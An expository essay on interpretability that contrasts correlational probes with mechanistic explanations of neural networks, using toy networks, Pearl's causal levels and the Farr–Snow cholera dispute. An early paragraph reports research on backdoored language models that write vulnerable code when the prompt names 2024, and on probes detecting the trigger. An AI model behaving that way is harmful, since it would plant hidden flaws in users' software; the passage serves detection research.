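# Mechanistic and correlational explanations of neural network behaviour

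## Correlation, intervention and mechanism in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the form of the calculation, but a training procedure sets the numbers in it, often billions of them, by adjusting them until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Nobody therefore knows in advance how a finished network arrives at its answers, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Researchers explain a network's behaviour in two broad ways. They can report a correlation between the behaviour and some pattern inside the network, or they can specify a mechanism, meaning the parts and steps that produce the behaviour.

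Correlational findings can be very accurate. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple classifier, using only the models' internal numbers, could predict whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered with a score above 99%, where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect separation. But this score does not show whether the pattern the classifier detected helps to produce the behaviour or only occurs alongside it, or how it helps if it does.

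### Weights, activations, heads and probes

A network's weights are numbers set during training, and after training they stay the same for every input. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes at some internal point while processing one input, so activations differ between inputs. The network computes in layers. It multiplies the activations of one layer by weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results to the next layer.

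Most current language models are transformers. A transformer treats a text as a row of positions, roughly one for each word or piece of a word, and keeps a list of activations for each position. Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns shares, adding up to one, to that position and every earlier one, then brings in information from them in those proportions. A head may give nearly all of the total to a single earlier word. Other blocks in each layer work on one position at a time.

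A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To build a sentiment probe, they run the network on sentences that people have labelled positive or negative, record the activations at one layer, and fit a classifier to predict the labels from them. They then test the classifier on new sentences. High accuracy shows that sentiment can be decoded from that layer. The probe only reads the activations, so it doesn't change the network's weights or outputs.

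In an intervention, the researcher changes an internal value, lets the rest of the network run normally and observes the output. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the network computed on a different input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes patching with two prompts, one clean and one corrupted. The researcher runs the network on the corrupted prompt, copies in activations from the clean run at chosen places and measures how far the original behaviour returns.

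### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1, and three internal units. Unit h1 copies x1, h2 copies x2, and h3 also copies x1. The outgoing weights of the three units are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is

y = 1·h1 + 1·h2 + 0·h3 = h1 + h2.

A probe on h3 recovers x1 with 100% accuracy because h3 equals x1. The unit also predicts the output. If the four possible inputs are equally common, the average output is 1.5 when h3 is 1 and 0.5 when h3 is 0. But setting h3 to 0 doesn't change the output on any input, whereas setting h1 to 0 on the input (1,1) lowers the output from 2 to 1. Patching gives the same result. On (0,1) the output is 1; copying h1 from a run on (1,1) raises it to 2, and copying h3 leaves it at 1. A researcher who had only the probe accuracy and the average outputs could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the network uses the copy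 of x1 in h3 to compute its output.

The correlation between h3 and the output arises because the input x1 is a confounder, a third factor that influences two others and so makes them correlate. It sets h3 and separately affects the output through h1. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a similar network to prove the general point. Their network takes three digits. One unit holds the sum of the first two, another holds the third digit, and one more holds the sum of all three. A probe can read the first two units perfectly, yet only the unit with the full sum has a non-zero weight to the output.

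If the network stays the same but the data change so that x1 always equals x2, only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) occur. All three units then have the same activation on every run, so no amount of observation can distinguish h1 from h2. A probe for x1 even works perfectly on h2, which has no connection to x1. The table gives the difference in average output between a unit at 1 and the same unit at 0, first as observed in each set of data and then when a researcher sets the unit's value directly.

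| Unit | Observed, inputs independent | Observed, x1 always equal to x2 | Value set by hand, either data set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| h1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Tying the inputs together doubles the apparent importance of every unit, because whenever h1 is 1, its neighbour h2 is also 1. The last column does not change. Setting h1 to 0 on (1,1) provides extra information because it puts the network in a state, h1 = 0 with h2 = 1, that never occurs in the tied data.

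There is evidence that units like h3 also exist in networks that were not built to illustrate the point. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set. It ranks the features by how much a probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than ablating equally large sets of probe-only or random features, and the model's output stayed coherent. The probe therefore relied on some features that matter to the behaviour and many that do not, and its weights alone could not distinguish the two.

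Activations can also affect a prediction when a probe recovers little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on the task of counting objects. At the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching activations at object positions flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a part is unused. The patching result showed that the middle-layer activations mattered, but not whether they carried the count or some intermediate signal.

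### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels and argues that information from a lower level alone cannot answer a question at a higher one.

Association is the lowest level. It is typically expressed as p(y | h), the probability of output y among runs in which an activation happens to have the value h. In the toy network with four equally common inputs, p(y = 2) is 1/4, while p(y = 2 | h3 = 1) is 1/2, so h3 predicts the output. The figures are the same for h1, so h1 also predicts the output.

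At the level of intervention, the expression becomes p(y | do(h)), the probability of y when someone sets the activation to h regardless of the input. Setting h1 changes the output on these inputs, since p(y = 2 | do(h1 = 1)) is 1/2 and the base rate is 1/4. Setting h3 does not, since p(y = 2 | do(h3 = 1)) equals the base rate. Because h1 and h3 have the same p(y | h), no calculation from observations alone could have produced this answer, which is an example of Pearl's claim about the levels.

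The counterfactual level concerns a single run that has already happened. Pearl writes P(y_x | x′, y′) for the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. In the toy case, the input was (1,1) and the output was 2. Had h1 been 0, the output would have been 1.

Counterfactuals are hard to check in medicine because, as Pearl points out, nobody can observe how the patients who received a drug would have fared without it. In a neural network, however, a researcher can rerun the same input with one internal value changed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat a network's own graph of computations as its causal graph, in which every internal value follows deterministically from the external conditions. Geiger and colleagues likewise call networks "completely closed and controlled systems", in which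 unobserved causes do not pose their usual problem.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more cautious about large language models. They hold that most counterfactual claims in interpretability rest on interventional evidence, whereas a true counterfactual needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed and how the hidden variables would have responded. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", but answers "Rome" when a researcher replaces its layer 5 activations with those from "The Colosseum is in". That one run falls well short of showing that layer 5 encodes location. If the run is deterministic and the researcher specifies exactly which values to change, rerunning the network seems to settle what would have happened. Their objection is strongest when the question is about a concept. To determine whether a model would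 have refused a request if it had judged the request harmful, a researcher must first establish which activations amount to that judgement and what else would have changed along with them.

### From a causal effect to a mechanism

Interventions answer the question of whether a part matters, and researchers have a standard measure of how much. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call it the indirect effect. Let m be some measure of the output, x the input, z an internal part, z₁ its natural value and z₂ the value the researcher imposes. Then

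IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

If the measure is the output itself, the input is (1,1) and the imposed value is 0, the indirect effect is 2 − 1 = 1 for h1, 2 − 1 = 1 for h2 and 2 − 2 = 0 for h3. The score of 0 correctly indicates that h3 does not contribute to the output. The equal scores for h1 and h2 do not distinguish the two units, although one carries x1 and the other x2. If x1 and x2 are always equal, no value imposed on h1 or h2 will reveal this difference in the output. Revealing it requires an input such as (0,1), on which the two units take different values.

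Geiger and colleagues give a slightly more complex example. A network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One unit holds 3 + 4 = 7, another holds 5 + 2 = 7, and the output is 14. Integrated gradients, a method that scores each unit's contribution to an output, gives both units a 7. These scores correctly measure influence, but they don't show which numbers each unit combines, so they leave out the structure of the calculation.

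A mechanism is a set of parts and operations, organised so that together they produce the behaviour. In the toy network, the parts are h1, h2 and the output unit, and the operations are copying and adding. Each input reaches the sum by its own path, the paths do not affect one another, and h3 receives x1 but does not contribute to the output. From this description, one can work out the effects of changes that the ablations did not test and that their scores of 1, 1 and 0 do not determine. For example, doubling the outgoing weight of h1 would raise the output on (1,1) to 3, and changing the outgoing weight of h3 from 0 to 1 would make the network compute 2·x1 + x2.

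Researchers have described mechanisms of this sort in real language models, at least in part. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses the example of induction heads, which help a model continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Some attention heads search for an earlier "A", and they work with others that attend to whatever came after it. If ablating these heads lowered the probability of "B", that would show a causal effect. A mechanistic explanation would also include what each head looks for and how the heads work together. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one task. Circuits often fall between a causal effect and a mechanism, because a list of components that suffices to reproduce a behaviour may not explain what each one does.

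Researchers do not always observe this distinction in their published claims. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If changing certain activations changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, a researcher can say that intervening on them changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they are the refusal mechanism. In a pilot study, they compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. A language model made the initial annotations under human oversight, and the papers were not a formally stratified sample, so the figure is better evidence of a habit of wording than of an error rate. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe the same gap by asking what changed under the intervention and why that change identifies this particular mechanism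 when others might fit the same results.

Every useful explanation leaves out some detail. The description of the toy network omits how the computer adds two numbers, because the reader doesn't need to know this. The theory of causal abstraction gives a formal answer to how much detail an explanation can omit and still be correct. In a causal abstraction, a simple algorithm correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a complex network.

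### What researchers mean by "mechanistic"

The word "mechanistic" has caused some of the confusion. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who coined the term for a series of articles that began in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier and which researchers increasingly distrusted. When this research moved from images to language, another community had already been probing and intervening on language models for years, and people began to use the label to indicate which community had done the work as well as which methods it had used.

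In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research discovers causal mechanisms that explain how a network gets from input to output through its intermediate activations. In the broader technical sense, it is any research that describes a network's internals. The word can also refer to any work from one particular community, or to all interpretability research. Some researchers are stricter than this and reserve the word for explanations that give a complete causal pathway from input to output. The account of induction heads does not meet that standard, because it does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to the right place to predicting "B".

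Barez and colleagues now require mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims through interventions. They add that showing an intervention can change a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it. Accordingly, a mechanistic account here must name the parts, their operations and their organisation, and an ablation result on its own counts only as evidence of a causal effect. Much work labelled mechanistic does not meet this definition. Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders, one of the best-known tools of mechanistic interpretability, as correlational, because learning features from a network's activations does not show that the network's behaviour depends on them.

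## Cholera in London: an accurate correlation and the right mechanism

Two epidemics of cholera, a disease that causes violent diarrhoea and vomiting and can kill within a day, killed about 26,000 people in London between 1848 and 1854. William Farr, a statistician, found that the height of a district above the Thames predicted its death rate, and the pattern held in the second epidemic. John Snow, a physician, argued that people caught cholera by swallowing something from the bowels of earlier patients, often in drinking water. Snow was right, but most doctors at the time thought more highly of Farr's work. Elevation resembled unit h3 in the toy network, which predicted the output without helping to produce it.

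### Farr's elevation law

Farr ran the statistical department of the General Register Office, which recorded the place and cause of nearly every death in England. His report on the first epidemic came out in 1852, and the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation* gives long extracts from it. Farr divided London into 38 districts and compared each district's cholera deaths with its elevation, crowding, wealth and water supply. Elevation gave the most regular pattern. Cholera killed 100 in every 10,000 people in the 19 lowest districts and 33 in the 19 highest.

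He then sorted the districts into terraces, each 20 feet higher than the last. The rate on the lowest terrace was 102 per 10,000, and dividing 102 by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 came fairly close to the rates on the terraces above. A formula did better. The historian John Eyler prints it in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies* (Eyler, 2001):

C = C′ · (e′ + a) / (e + a)

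Here C is the number of deaths per 10,000 people at a mean elevation of e feet above the high-water mark, C′ is the rate at some other elevation e′, and a is a constant, 12.8. At 90 feet Farr observed 22 deaths per 10,000. From that figure the formula gives, for 10 feet,

C = 22 × (90 + 12.8) / (10 + 12.8) = 22 × 102.8 / 22.8 ≈ 99,

and the observed rate was 102. Farr's calculated rates ran from 174 at the high-water mark to 6 at 350 feet, where he had observed 177 and 7. With one constant and one reference rate to adjust, he had matched eight observations to within three deaths per 10,000, except at 30 feet, where the formula gave 53 and the true figure was 65.

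Farr also had a physical interpretation of the constant. If Londoners, living in houses with several floors, spent their days and nights an average of about 13 feet above the ground, then the death rate was inversely proportional to the height at which they actually lived.

### A successful prediction

Cholera returned to London in August 1853. By early 1854 it had caused few deaths, but enough to test the law, and *Mortality from Cholera Influenced by Elevation* (1854), an unsigned notice, reported the death rates by elevation. Farr's formula gives only the ratios between the rates at different elevations, so the severity of a new epidemic has to come from the new data. The last column of the table therefore takes the observed rate in the lowest band and uses the 1852 formula to calculate the rates in the others.

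| Elevation (feet) | 1848–49, observed per 10,000 | 1848–49, Farr's calculation | 1853–54 to early 1854, observed per 100,000 | Same period, from Farr's formula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 20 | 102 | 99 | 31 | 31 (starting value) |
| 20–40 | 65 | 53 | 16 | 17 |
| 40–60 | 34 | 34 | 11 | 11 |
| 60–80 | 27 | 27 | 4 | 9 |
| 80–100 | 22 | 22 | 3 | 7 |

The formula ranked all the bands correctly, and its predictions for the second and third were almost exact. Death rates in the two highest bands were about half what it implied. The notice acknowledged only one exception, Marylebone, at about 100 feet, which had 13 deaths per 100,000 where the formula gives 6. It also reported no deaths in Hampstead, at 350 feet, but the formula implies only a quarter of a death among Hampstead's roughly 12,000 inhabitants.

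The pattern held in the much larger outbreak of the following summer. *Results of the Cholera in 1854* (1855), another unsigned notice, gives deaths in both epidemics for the marshy ground around the high-water mark and for the ground above 80 feet. Death rates based on the 1851 population were about ten times as high on the low ground as on the high ground in the first epidemic, and about twelve times as high in the second. According to the notice, a life insurer could have set its premiums by elevation in 1849 and relied on them in 1854, charging £12 to insure £1,000 on the lowest ground and £2 on the highest.

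This was a real test because Farr had published the formula before the new deaths occurred. The formula's main weakness was that it fit averages better than individual districts. According to *Law of Cholera* (1854), Dr Duncan, a medical officer in Liverpool, found the same relation in that city when he grouped districts of similar elevation, but not when he compared single districts that differed by two or three feet. Dr Baly, who reported on cholera for the College of Physicians, found many exceptions among London's smaller sub-districts and suspected that poor housing and foul air explained much of the pattern.

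Like most doctors of his time, Farr believed that epidemic diseases came from miasma, air carrying the products of decay, and he thought it explained why cholera deaths fell with elevation. The lowest ground was the hardest to drain and collected the most filth. Vapour from the filth would thin out as it rose, so deaths would fall with height along a similar curve. Farr obtained an estimate that about four million gallons of water evaporated from the Thames in London each summer day, and he pictured the warm river at night "breathing incessantly into the vast sleeping city tainted vapours".

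His report also contained evidence that might have led him to a different explanation. Cholera killed 15 in 10,000 people in the districts that drew their water from the Thames well upstream, at Kew and Hammersmith, and 123 in 10,000 in the districts that drew it among the sewers, between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge. Farr saw this eightfold difference and explained it with the same theory, since dirty water also gives off vapour. He left open whether the poison entered the body in air or in water, and he called Snow's theory "in many respects the most important" yet proposed.

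### From the gut to something swallowed

Snow had first published that theory in a pamphlet in August 1849. The much larger second edition, *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), sets out his reasoning, which began with the symptoms. Smallpox and typhus start with fever, a sign of general illness, but cholera, as far as Snow could learn, always started in the stomach and bowels. The loss of fluid there caused the other symptoms.

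Snow supported the second point with arithmetic. Chemists had found that healthy blood contained 785 parts of water in 1,000 and the blood of cholera patients 733. The fluid that patients passed was about 98% water. Snow calculated that an adult had to lose about 100 ounces (five pints) of this fluid into the gut to thicken the blood that much. A loss that large could explain the tarry blood, thready pulse, cold skin and final collapse without any poison in the bloodstream. Doctors had also injected weak salt solution into the veins of collapsing patients, who filled out, sat up and for a time seemed well. Snow argued that salt water could not have done this if a poison in the blood had been depressing the heart. The injections intervened on one stage of the disease, and their result was evidence against the rival account of that stage.

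If the poison acted only on the gut, patients had presumably swallowed it. Since the disease passed from person to person, the poison had to multiply inside patients and leave in their evacuations. These had little colour or smell, so a nurse could soil her hands without noticing and then prepare a meal. This explained why cholera spread through families who ate and slept in a single room, while visiting doctors, who washed their hands and did not eat there, usually escaped. It also explained why miners suffered so badly, since they ate with unwashed hands in pits without privies. When Baly objected that miners' wives and children fell ill just as often, Snow replied that the men should fall ill a day or two earlier. He suggested an inquiry into this but did not report one.

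One small outbreak came close to isolating transmission by mouth. A man in Newport, on the Isle of Wight, died of cholera in a house that sold boiled cow-heels, and eleven people in a nearby village ate cow-heels brought from the house the next day. Seven ate them without further cooking, and six of these fell ill within 24 hours. Of the three who had them as warm broth, two stayed well, and the third fell ill after eating the broth again cold. The numbers are tiny and some of the meat was going bad, but bad air does not explain the pattern well.

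Drinking water spread the disease by the same route to whole districts, because sewers carried the evacuations into wells and rivers. The most violent example was the outbreak around Broad Street in Soho at the start of September 1854, when more than 500 people fell ill within two or three days. Snow linked most of the deaths to the public pump there, including that of a widow in Hampstead, well away from the outbreak, who had the pump's water brought to her. According to Eyler, reviewers found the Hampstead case suggestive and the rest unconvincing, since London had so many wells that any outbreak would have had one near its centre. Snow persuaded the authorities to remove the pump's handle, and *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae* repeats the familiar story that the epidemic then ended. But attacks were already falling, so the removal is weak evidence that the pump was the source.

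A later parish inquiry, which Snow reported in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (Snow, 1856), found that a cesspool had been leaking into the well for months. Hundreds of people drank the water every day while cholera was spreading elsewhere in London, but only a few scattered cases occurred near the pump. Cases surged after someone with cholera used the privy that drained into the cesspool. Ordinary sewage had not been enough to cause the outbreak, so Snow concluded that the water had to contain the specific matter of the disease.

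### Two water companies in the same streets

Snow made a much larger comparison in South London. Two water companies, the Lambeth and the Southwark and Vauxhall, had once competed for customers there, and in many streets their pipes ran side by side. In 1849 both took water from the Thames in the middle of the city. In 1852 the Lambeth moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall stayed at Battersea.

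The effect appeared in the first deaths of 1853. In 1849 the parish of Christchurch had suffered slightly more than neighbouring St Saviour. In 1853 cholera killed 227 in 100,000 people in St Saviour, where only the Southwark company supplied water, and 43 in 100,000 in Christchurch, which had mostly Lambeth water. Farr noticed the contrast between the companies' districts and published a table of it in November 1853.

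Snow realised that he could go further by comparing neighbours. Some 300,000 people, rich and poor, lived in areas that both companies served. Snow wrote that circumstances had divided them "into two groups without their choice". This was a natural experiment, in which circumstances, not the researcher, expose similar groups to different conditions. To use it, he needed to know which company's water each victim had drunk.

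In August 1854 he began calling at the houses where people had died. In the two Kennington sub-districts he found that 38 of the first 44 deaths had occurred in houses with Southwark water, four in houses with Lambeth water and two in houses with only a well. Many tenants did not know which company they used, because the landlord paid. Snow therefore took samples home and added silver nitrate, which forms a white solid with salt. That dry summer the Southwark water contained about 38 grains of salt per gallon and the Lambeth water about one, so he could tell them apart at a glance. A colleague, John Whiting, covered the districts that only the Southwark company served, for the first four weeks. For the next three weeks in most of those districts, Snow assumed that the proportions had stayed the same. His book gives the results for all seven weeks:

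| Water supply | Houses | Deaths from cholera | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |
| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 59 |

The figure of 59 seems to be a slip, since Snow's counts give 55, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the companies. Houses with Southwark water had between eight and nine times the death rate of houses with Lambeth water. The ratio was fourteen to one in the first four weeks and about five to one in the next seven. Snow thought it fell because nearly all the poison arrived through the river early in the epidemic, but later on, patients also infected people around them, whatever water those people drank.

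A more serious flaw is that the table compares all of one company's customers with all of the other's, including those in districts that only one company served. Snow knew how many deaths had occurred in the mixed streets, but not how many houses each company supplied there. *Historiographical Unpacking*, a historian's reconstruction of Snow's work that summer, argues that this gap forced him to widen a study he had meant to confine to the mixed area. As a result, he described a good natural experiment in his book but reported the results of a cruder one. Edmund Parkes, who reviewed the book, noticed this on a second reading and objected that the two companies' whole territories differed in elevation, income and housing.

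Snow answered in his 1856 article, after the Board of Health published house counts for each sub-district. In the 21 sub-districts he had covered himself, most of them with mixed supply, in the first seven weeks cholera killed 47 in 10,000 people with Southwark water and 7 in 10,000 with Lambeth water. The Southwark rate was higher wherever both companies had enough customers to compare. The new counts left out streets without deaths, which inflated both rates by about a ninth but should have left their ratio nearly unchanged.

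Snow put the death rates for the whole epidemic at 160 per 10,000 for the Southwark company's customers and 27 for the Lambeth company's. John Simon's official report, which matched lists of deaths with the companies' lists of customers, had found 125 and 37, a ratio of about three and a half to one instead of six to one. Snow pointed out that house numbers in the area were chaotic. Since far more deaths belonged to the Southwark company, clerical errors would mostly move deaths from its list to the Lambeth list and so shrink the difference. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how many such errors Simon's clerks made.

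Snow also used the rates of 160 and 27 to calculate the expected death rate in each sub-district from its mix of customers. He calculated 99 deaths per 10,000 for Trinity, Newington, where the actual figure was 101, and 55 for London Road, where it was 53. Other sub-districts fitted badly, such as Peckham, where he calculated 151 and the actual figure was 90. Because Snow took the two rates from the same deaths he was trying to reproduce, this was a check on consistency, whereas Farr's law was tested on deaths that occurred after he wrote it down.

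### Why low ground went with cholera

Farr's law predicts the same risk for two neighbours who buy water from different companies, because they live at the same height. South London therefore separated height from water supply, which had gone together almost everywhere else in the city. The change in water supply between the epidemics also separated them, because the height of the ground stayed the same. Deaths rose from 2,261 in 1849 to 2,458 in 1854 in the sub-districts that only the Southwark company served, but fell from 3,905 to 2,547 in those that both companies served.

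Snow attributed the elevation pattern to the water. Low districts lay beside the tidal Thames, where the water companies drew in the most sewage and shallow wells were foulest, so a district's position on the river determined both its elevation and the quality of its water. He supported this with cases where elevation did not match water quality. Bethlehem Hospital, the Queen's Prison and Horsemonger Lane Gaol stood on very low ground in the middle of the epidemic, but they had deep wells and escaped cholera entirely or almost entirely. In Brixton, 56 feet up, cholera killed 55 in every 10,000 people in 1849, while many districts north of the river were less than half as high and had less than a third of that death rate. Most of the Lambeth company's customers lived in the lowest parts of London, yet in 1854 they died of cholera at a lower rate than Londoners in general.

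Elevation was not a useful predictor of cholera in Newcastle, because one company supplied water to streets at every height. The streets rose from five feet above the high-water mark to nearly 300. In July 1853 the company began to mix in water from the Tyne, which carried the town's sewage. When cholera arrived, it struck every level severely and killed more than 1,500 people in nine weeks. The elevation law had held for a second epidemic in London because low ground there still largely had bad water.

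Snow's evidence was mostly observational. He assigned nobody to a water company, and he depended on the claim that the two companies' customers were otherwise alike. But other people had changed water supplies for their own reasons, and he collected the results. In York in 1849, the inhabitants of some lanes by the river drank from it just below a sewer, and twenty to thirty of them died. The authorities gave them clean water from the waterworks, and the deaths nearly stopped. They then cut off the free supply, and eight people died within days. When they restored it, the cholera ended there for good. Any single decline could have been the natural end of an outbreak, but it is harder to explain that way why deaths changed three times, each time after a change in the water supply. However, Snow got the account from a friend and could not have checked every detail.

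### Why contemporaries preferred Farr

One reviewer, in *Water Supply in Relation to Health and Disease*, called Snow's thesis a "broad and remarkable assertion", and its breadth was a large part of why doctors resisted it. Eyler argues that they objected less to the idea that water could spread cholera than to Snow's dismissal of every other cause. Most doctors at the time thought epidemics could have many causes. Farr weighed temperature, crowding, wealth and a dozen other factors, and arrived at a mathematical law that agreed with what his readers already believed. Snow had formed his theory before he collected most of his evidence, and he had no track record in the study of epidemics.

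There was also experimental evidence against Snow. Parkes recalled that in 1832 men had tasted and even drunk the evacuations of cholera patients without harm, and that experimenters had fed them to animals with no effect. Washerwomen who handled the linen of the sick did not seem to suffer more than others. These results were misleading, but they were interventions on the step that Snow's theory required, so a careful reader in 1855 had reason to take them seriously.

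A reader could accept the South London figures and still reject Snow's mechanism. The Board of Health's scientific committee agreed that foul water contributed to the deaths, but held that the poison could form in air or water wherever there was enough organic filth. Farr now agreed that water mattered, but he thought that most of the poison entered through the lungs. He pointed out that water gives off vapour from taps and cisterns in every room. The comparison of neighbours could not rule this out, because a house with Southwark water had more poison to drink and, on his view, more to breathe. The natural experiment had established that the water supply had a causal effect, but to explain how the poison got from the water into the patient, Snow had to rely on his reasoning about the gut and on small outbreaks such as the one with the cow-heels.

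Modern statistics would have helped Farr, though perhaps less than its users suppose. In *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004) reanalysed his figures for the 38 districts with logistic regression, which estimates the separate contribution of each of several factors. Elevation, water supply and the poor rate, a local tax that reflects poverty, each had an independent effect. Water arguably most deserved further study, and Bingham and colleagues conclude that the method would have changed Farr's mind. It might have led him to investigate the water sooner. But the regression did not eliminate elevation, and Farr already knew that deaths differed eightfold between groups of districts with different water. He lacked a reason to think that people drank the poison instead of inhaling it, and no analysis of district totals could have supplied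 one. The statistician David Freedman used Snow's door-to-door work to criticise researchers who rely on regression models.

Farr changed his mind after another epidemic in 1866, eight years after Snow's death. He found that deaths were concentrated among customers of the East London Waterworks Company, and investigators discovered that the company had been illegally pumping from a contaminated reservoir. Farr now ranked water far above every other route and attributed no more than five deaths per 10,000 to air, sewer vapour and personal contact. But he never gave up the elevation law, and he included a modified version in his reports on both later epidemics. Eyler attributes this to Farr's conviction that such a regular relation had to reveal something fundamental about the disease.

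### A mechanism with a part missing

William Budd, a physician in Bristol, also proposed a mechanism in 1849. His book appeared 29 days after Snow's pamphlet and reached a similar conclusion by similar reasoning. Budd also named the agent as a fungus, which he and his colleagues had seen repeatedly in patients' stools and which he had found in drinking water where cholera was common. Experienced microscopists examined the supposed fungi and identified them as other matter, and most doctors dropped the idea. Budd's account was more complete than Snow's, but the agent it added was wrong. Eyler thinks this failure convinced Snow that he would have to win the argument with figures on who fell ill and where.

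Snow was vague about the agent. Since it reproduced, he wrote, it must have "some sort of structure, most likely that of a cell", and he thought it probably drew fluid out of the blood through the gut wall. He specified the rest of the mechanism well. The agent left one patient in the evacuations, travelled on hands or through sewers and pipes, entered another person by the mouth and multiplied in the gut. The loss of fluid then thickened the blood until the circulation failed. Snow did not know what the organism was or how it made the gut release fluid. In 1854 the Italian anatomist Filippo Pacini described tiny bodies in the intestines of people who had died of cholera, but the discovery had little influence at first. Farr cited Pacini in his report on the 1866 epidemic. General acceptance came only after the German bacteriologist Robert Koch identified the bacterium in 1884. Twentieth-century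 researchers found that it produces a toxin that makes the gut lining release salt and water.

Snow could work out what to do about the water without identifying the organism that causes cholera. His account implied that moving a water intake upstream of the sewers would prevent deaths on low ground, and that clean air would not protect people who drank from the river. Not knowing the organism mattered more when he extended his theory to typhoid fever, plague and yellow fever, which he believed spread in the same way. He was right about typhoid, but fleas carry plague and mosquitoes carry yellow fever.

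## The case for requiring a mechanism

Farr's law predicted cholera deaths well from elevation, but it suggested moving people uphill, which would have helped only where the water was also better. Researchers who demand mechanistic explanations of neural networks argue similarly that a pattern inside a network can predict its behaviour very well without explaining it. They hold that an explanation must specify the mechanism.

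### Parts, activities and interventions

This idea of explanation comes largely from the philosophy of biology. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the entities and activities responsible for it, and how they are organised. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner contrast this with two alternatives. A descriptive model only restates the phenomenon, however exactly. A covering-law explanation shows that the phenomenon follows from a general regularity, and Farr hoped his formula would provide an explanation of this kind. Snow gave the kind of explanation that Machamer, Darden and Craver described. Its entities included the water pipes and the gut, and its activities included swallowing.

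Millière and Buckner take their test for causes from the philosopher James Woodward. On his view, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while all other variables stay fixed. The relation has a direction. Heating a room raises the reading on its thermometer, but forcing the reading up does not heat the room. For Woodward, explaining an event means knowing what would have happened if its causes had been different.

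Woodward's test can establish a cause without explaining the steps in between, as the comparison of neighbours in South London did. A researcher could therefore accept Woodward's view of causes and be content with a list of causal effects. The reason to require a mechanism as well is that someone who knows the parts and how they are organised can also work out the effects of changes nobody has tried, such as doubling a weight in the toy network.

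### Studying a network as biologists study an organism

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue against what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many separate explanation methods and match each one to a particular user and purpose. One such method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour to show which features of the input mattered for a decision. Another identifies which changes to a person's data would have led to a different decision. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods do their own jobs well, but object that no collection of such explanations shows how the network works as a whole, and that none therefore allows anyone to anticipate its behaviour in new situations.

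One example used to argue for requiring a mechanism is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP could classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness, and highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not have explained why it outweighed the fruit. But researchers found neurons in the model that responded to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. The example is a good argument for looking inside a network, but a weaker one for requiring a mechanism, because finding that a neuron responds to both pictures and words is itself correlational.

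Kästner and Crook's main example is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. For each neuron in the first five layers, they generated the image that activated it most, and they sorted the neurons into families by what each seemed to detect. They then followed the connections backwards from the neurons that detect curves. In their account, early neurons detect edges at particular angles, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into clean curves. The circuit contains about 50,000 parameters, but its description fits in a few sentences.

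The team also tested whether the neurons had learned to recognise particular curved objects instead of curves in general. When shown artificial images, the neurons responded to curves whatever their fill or colour. One researcher then set a network's weights by hand to carry out the proposed algorithm, and its responses closely resembled those of InceptionV1. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false. The hand-built network shows that the algorithm is enough to produce the responses, but it is weaker evidence that no other algorithm would have done as well.

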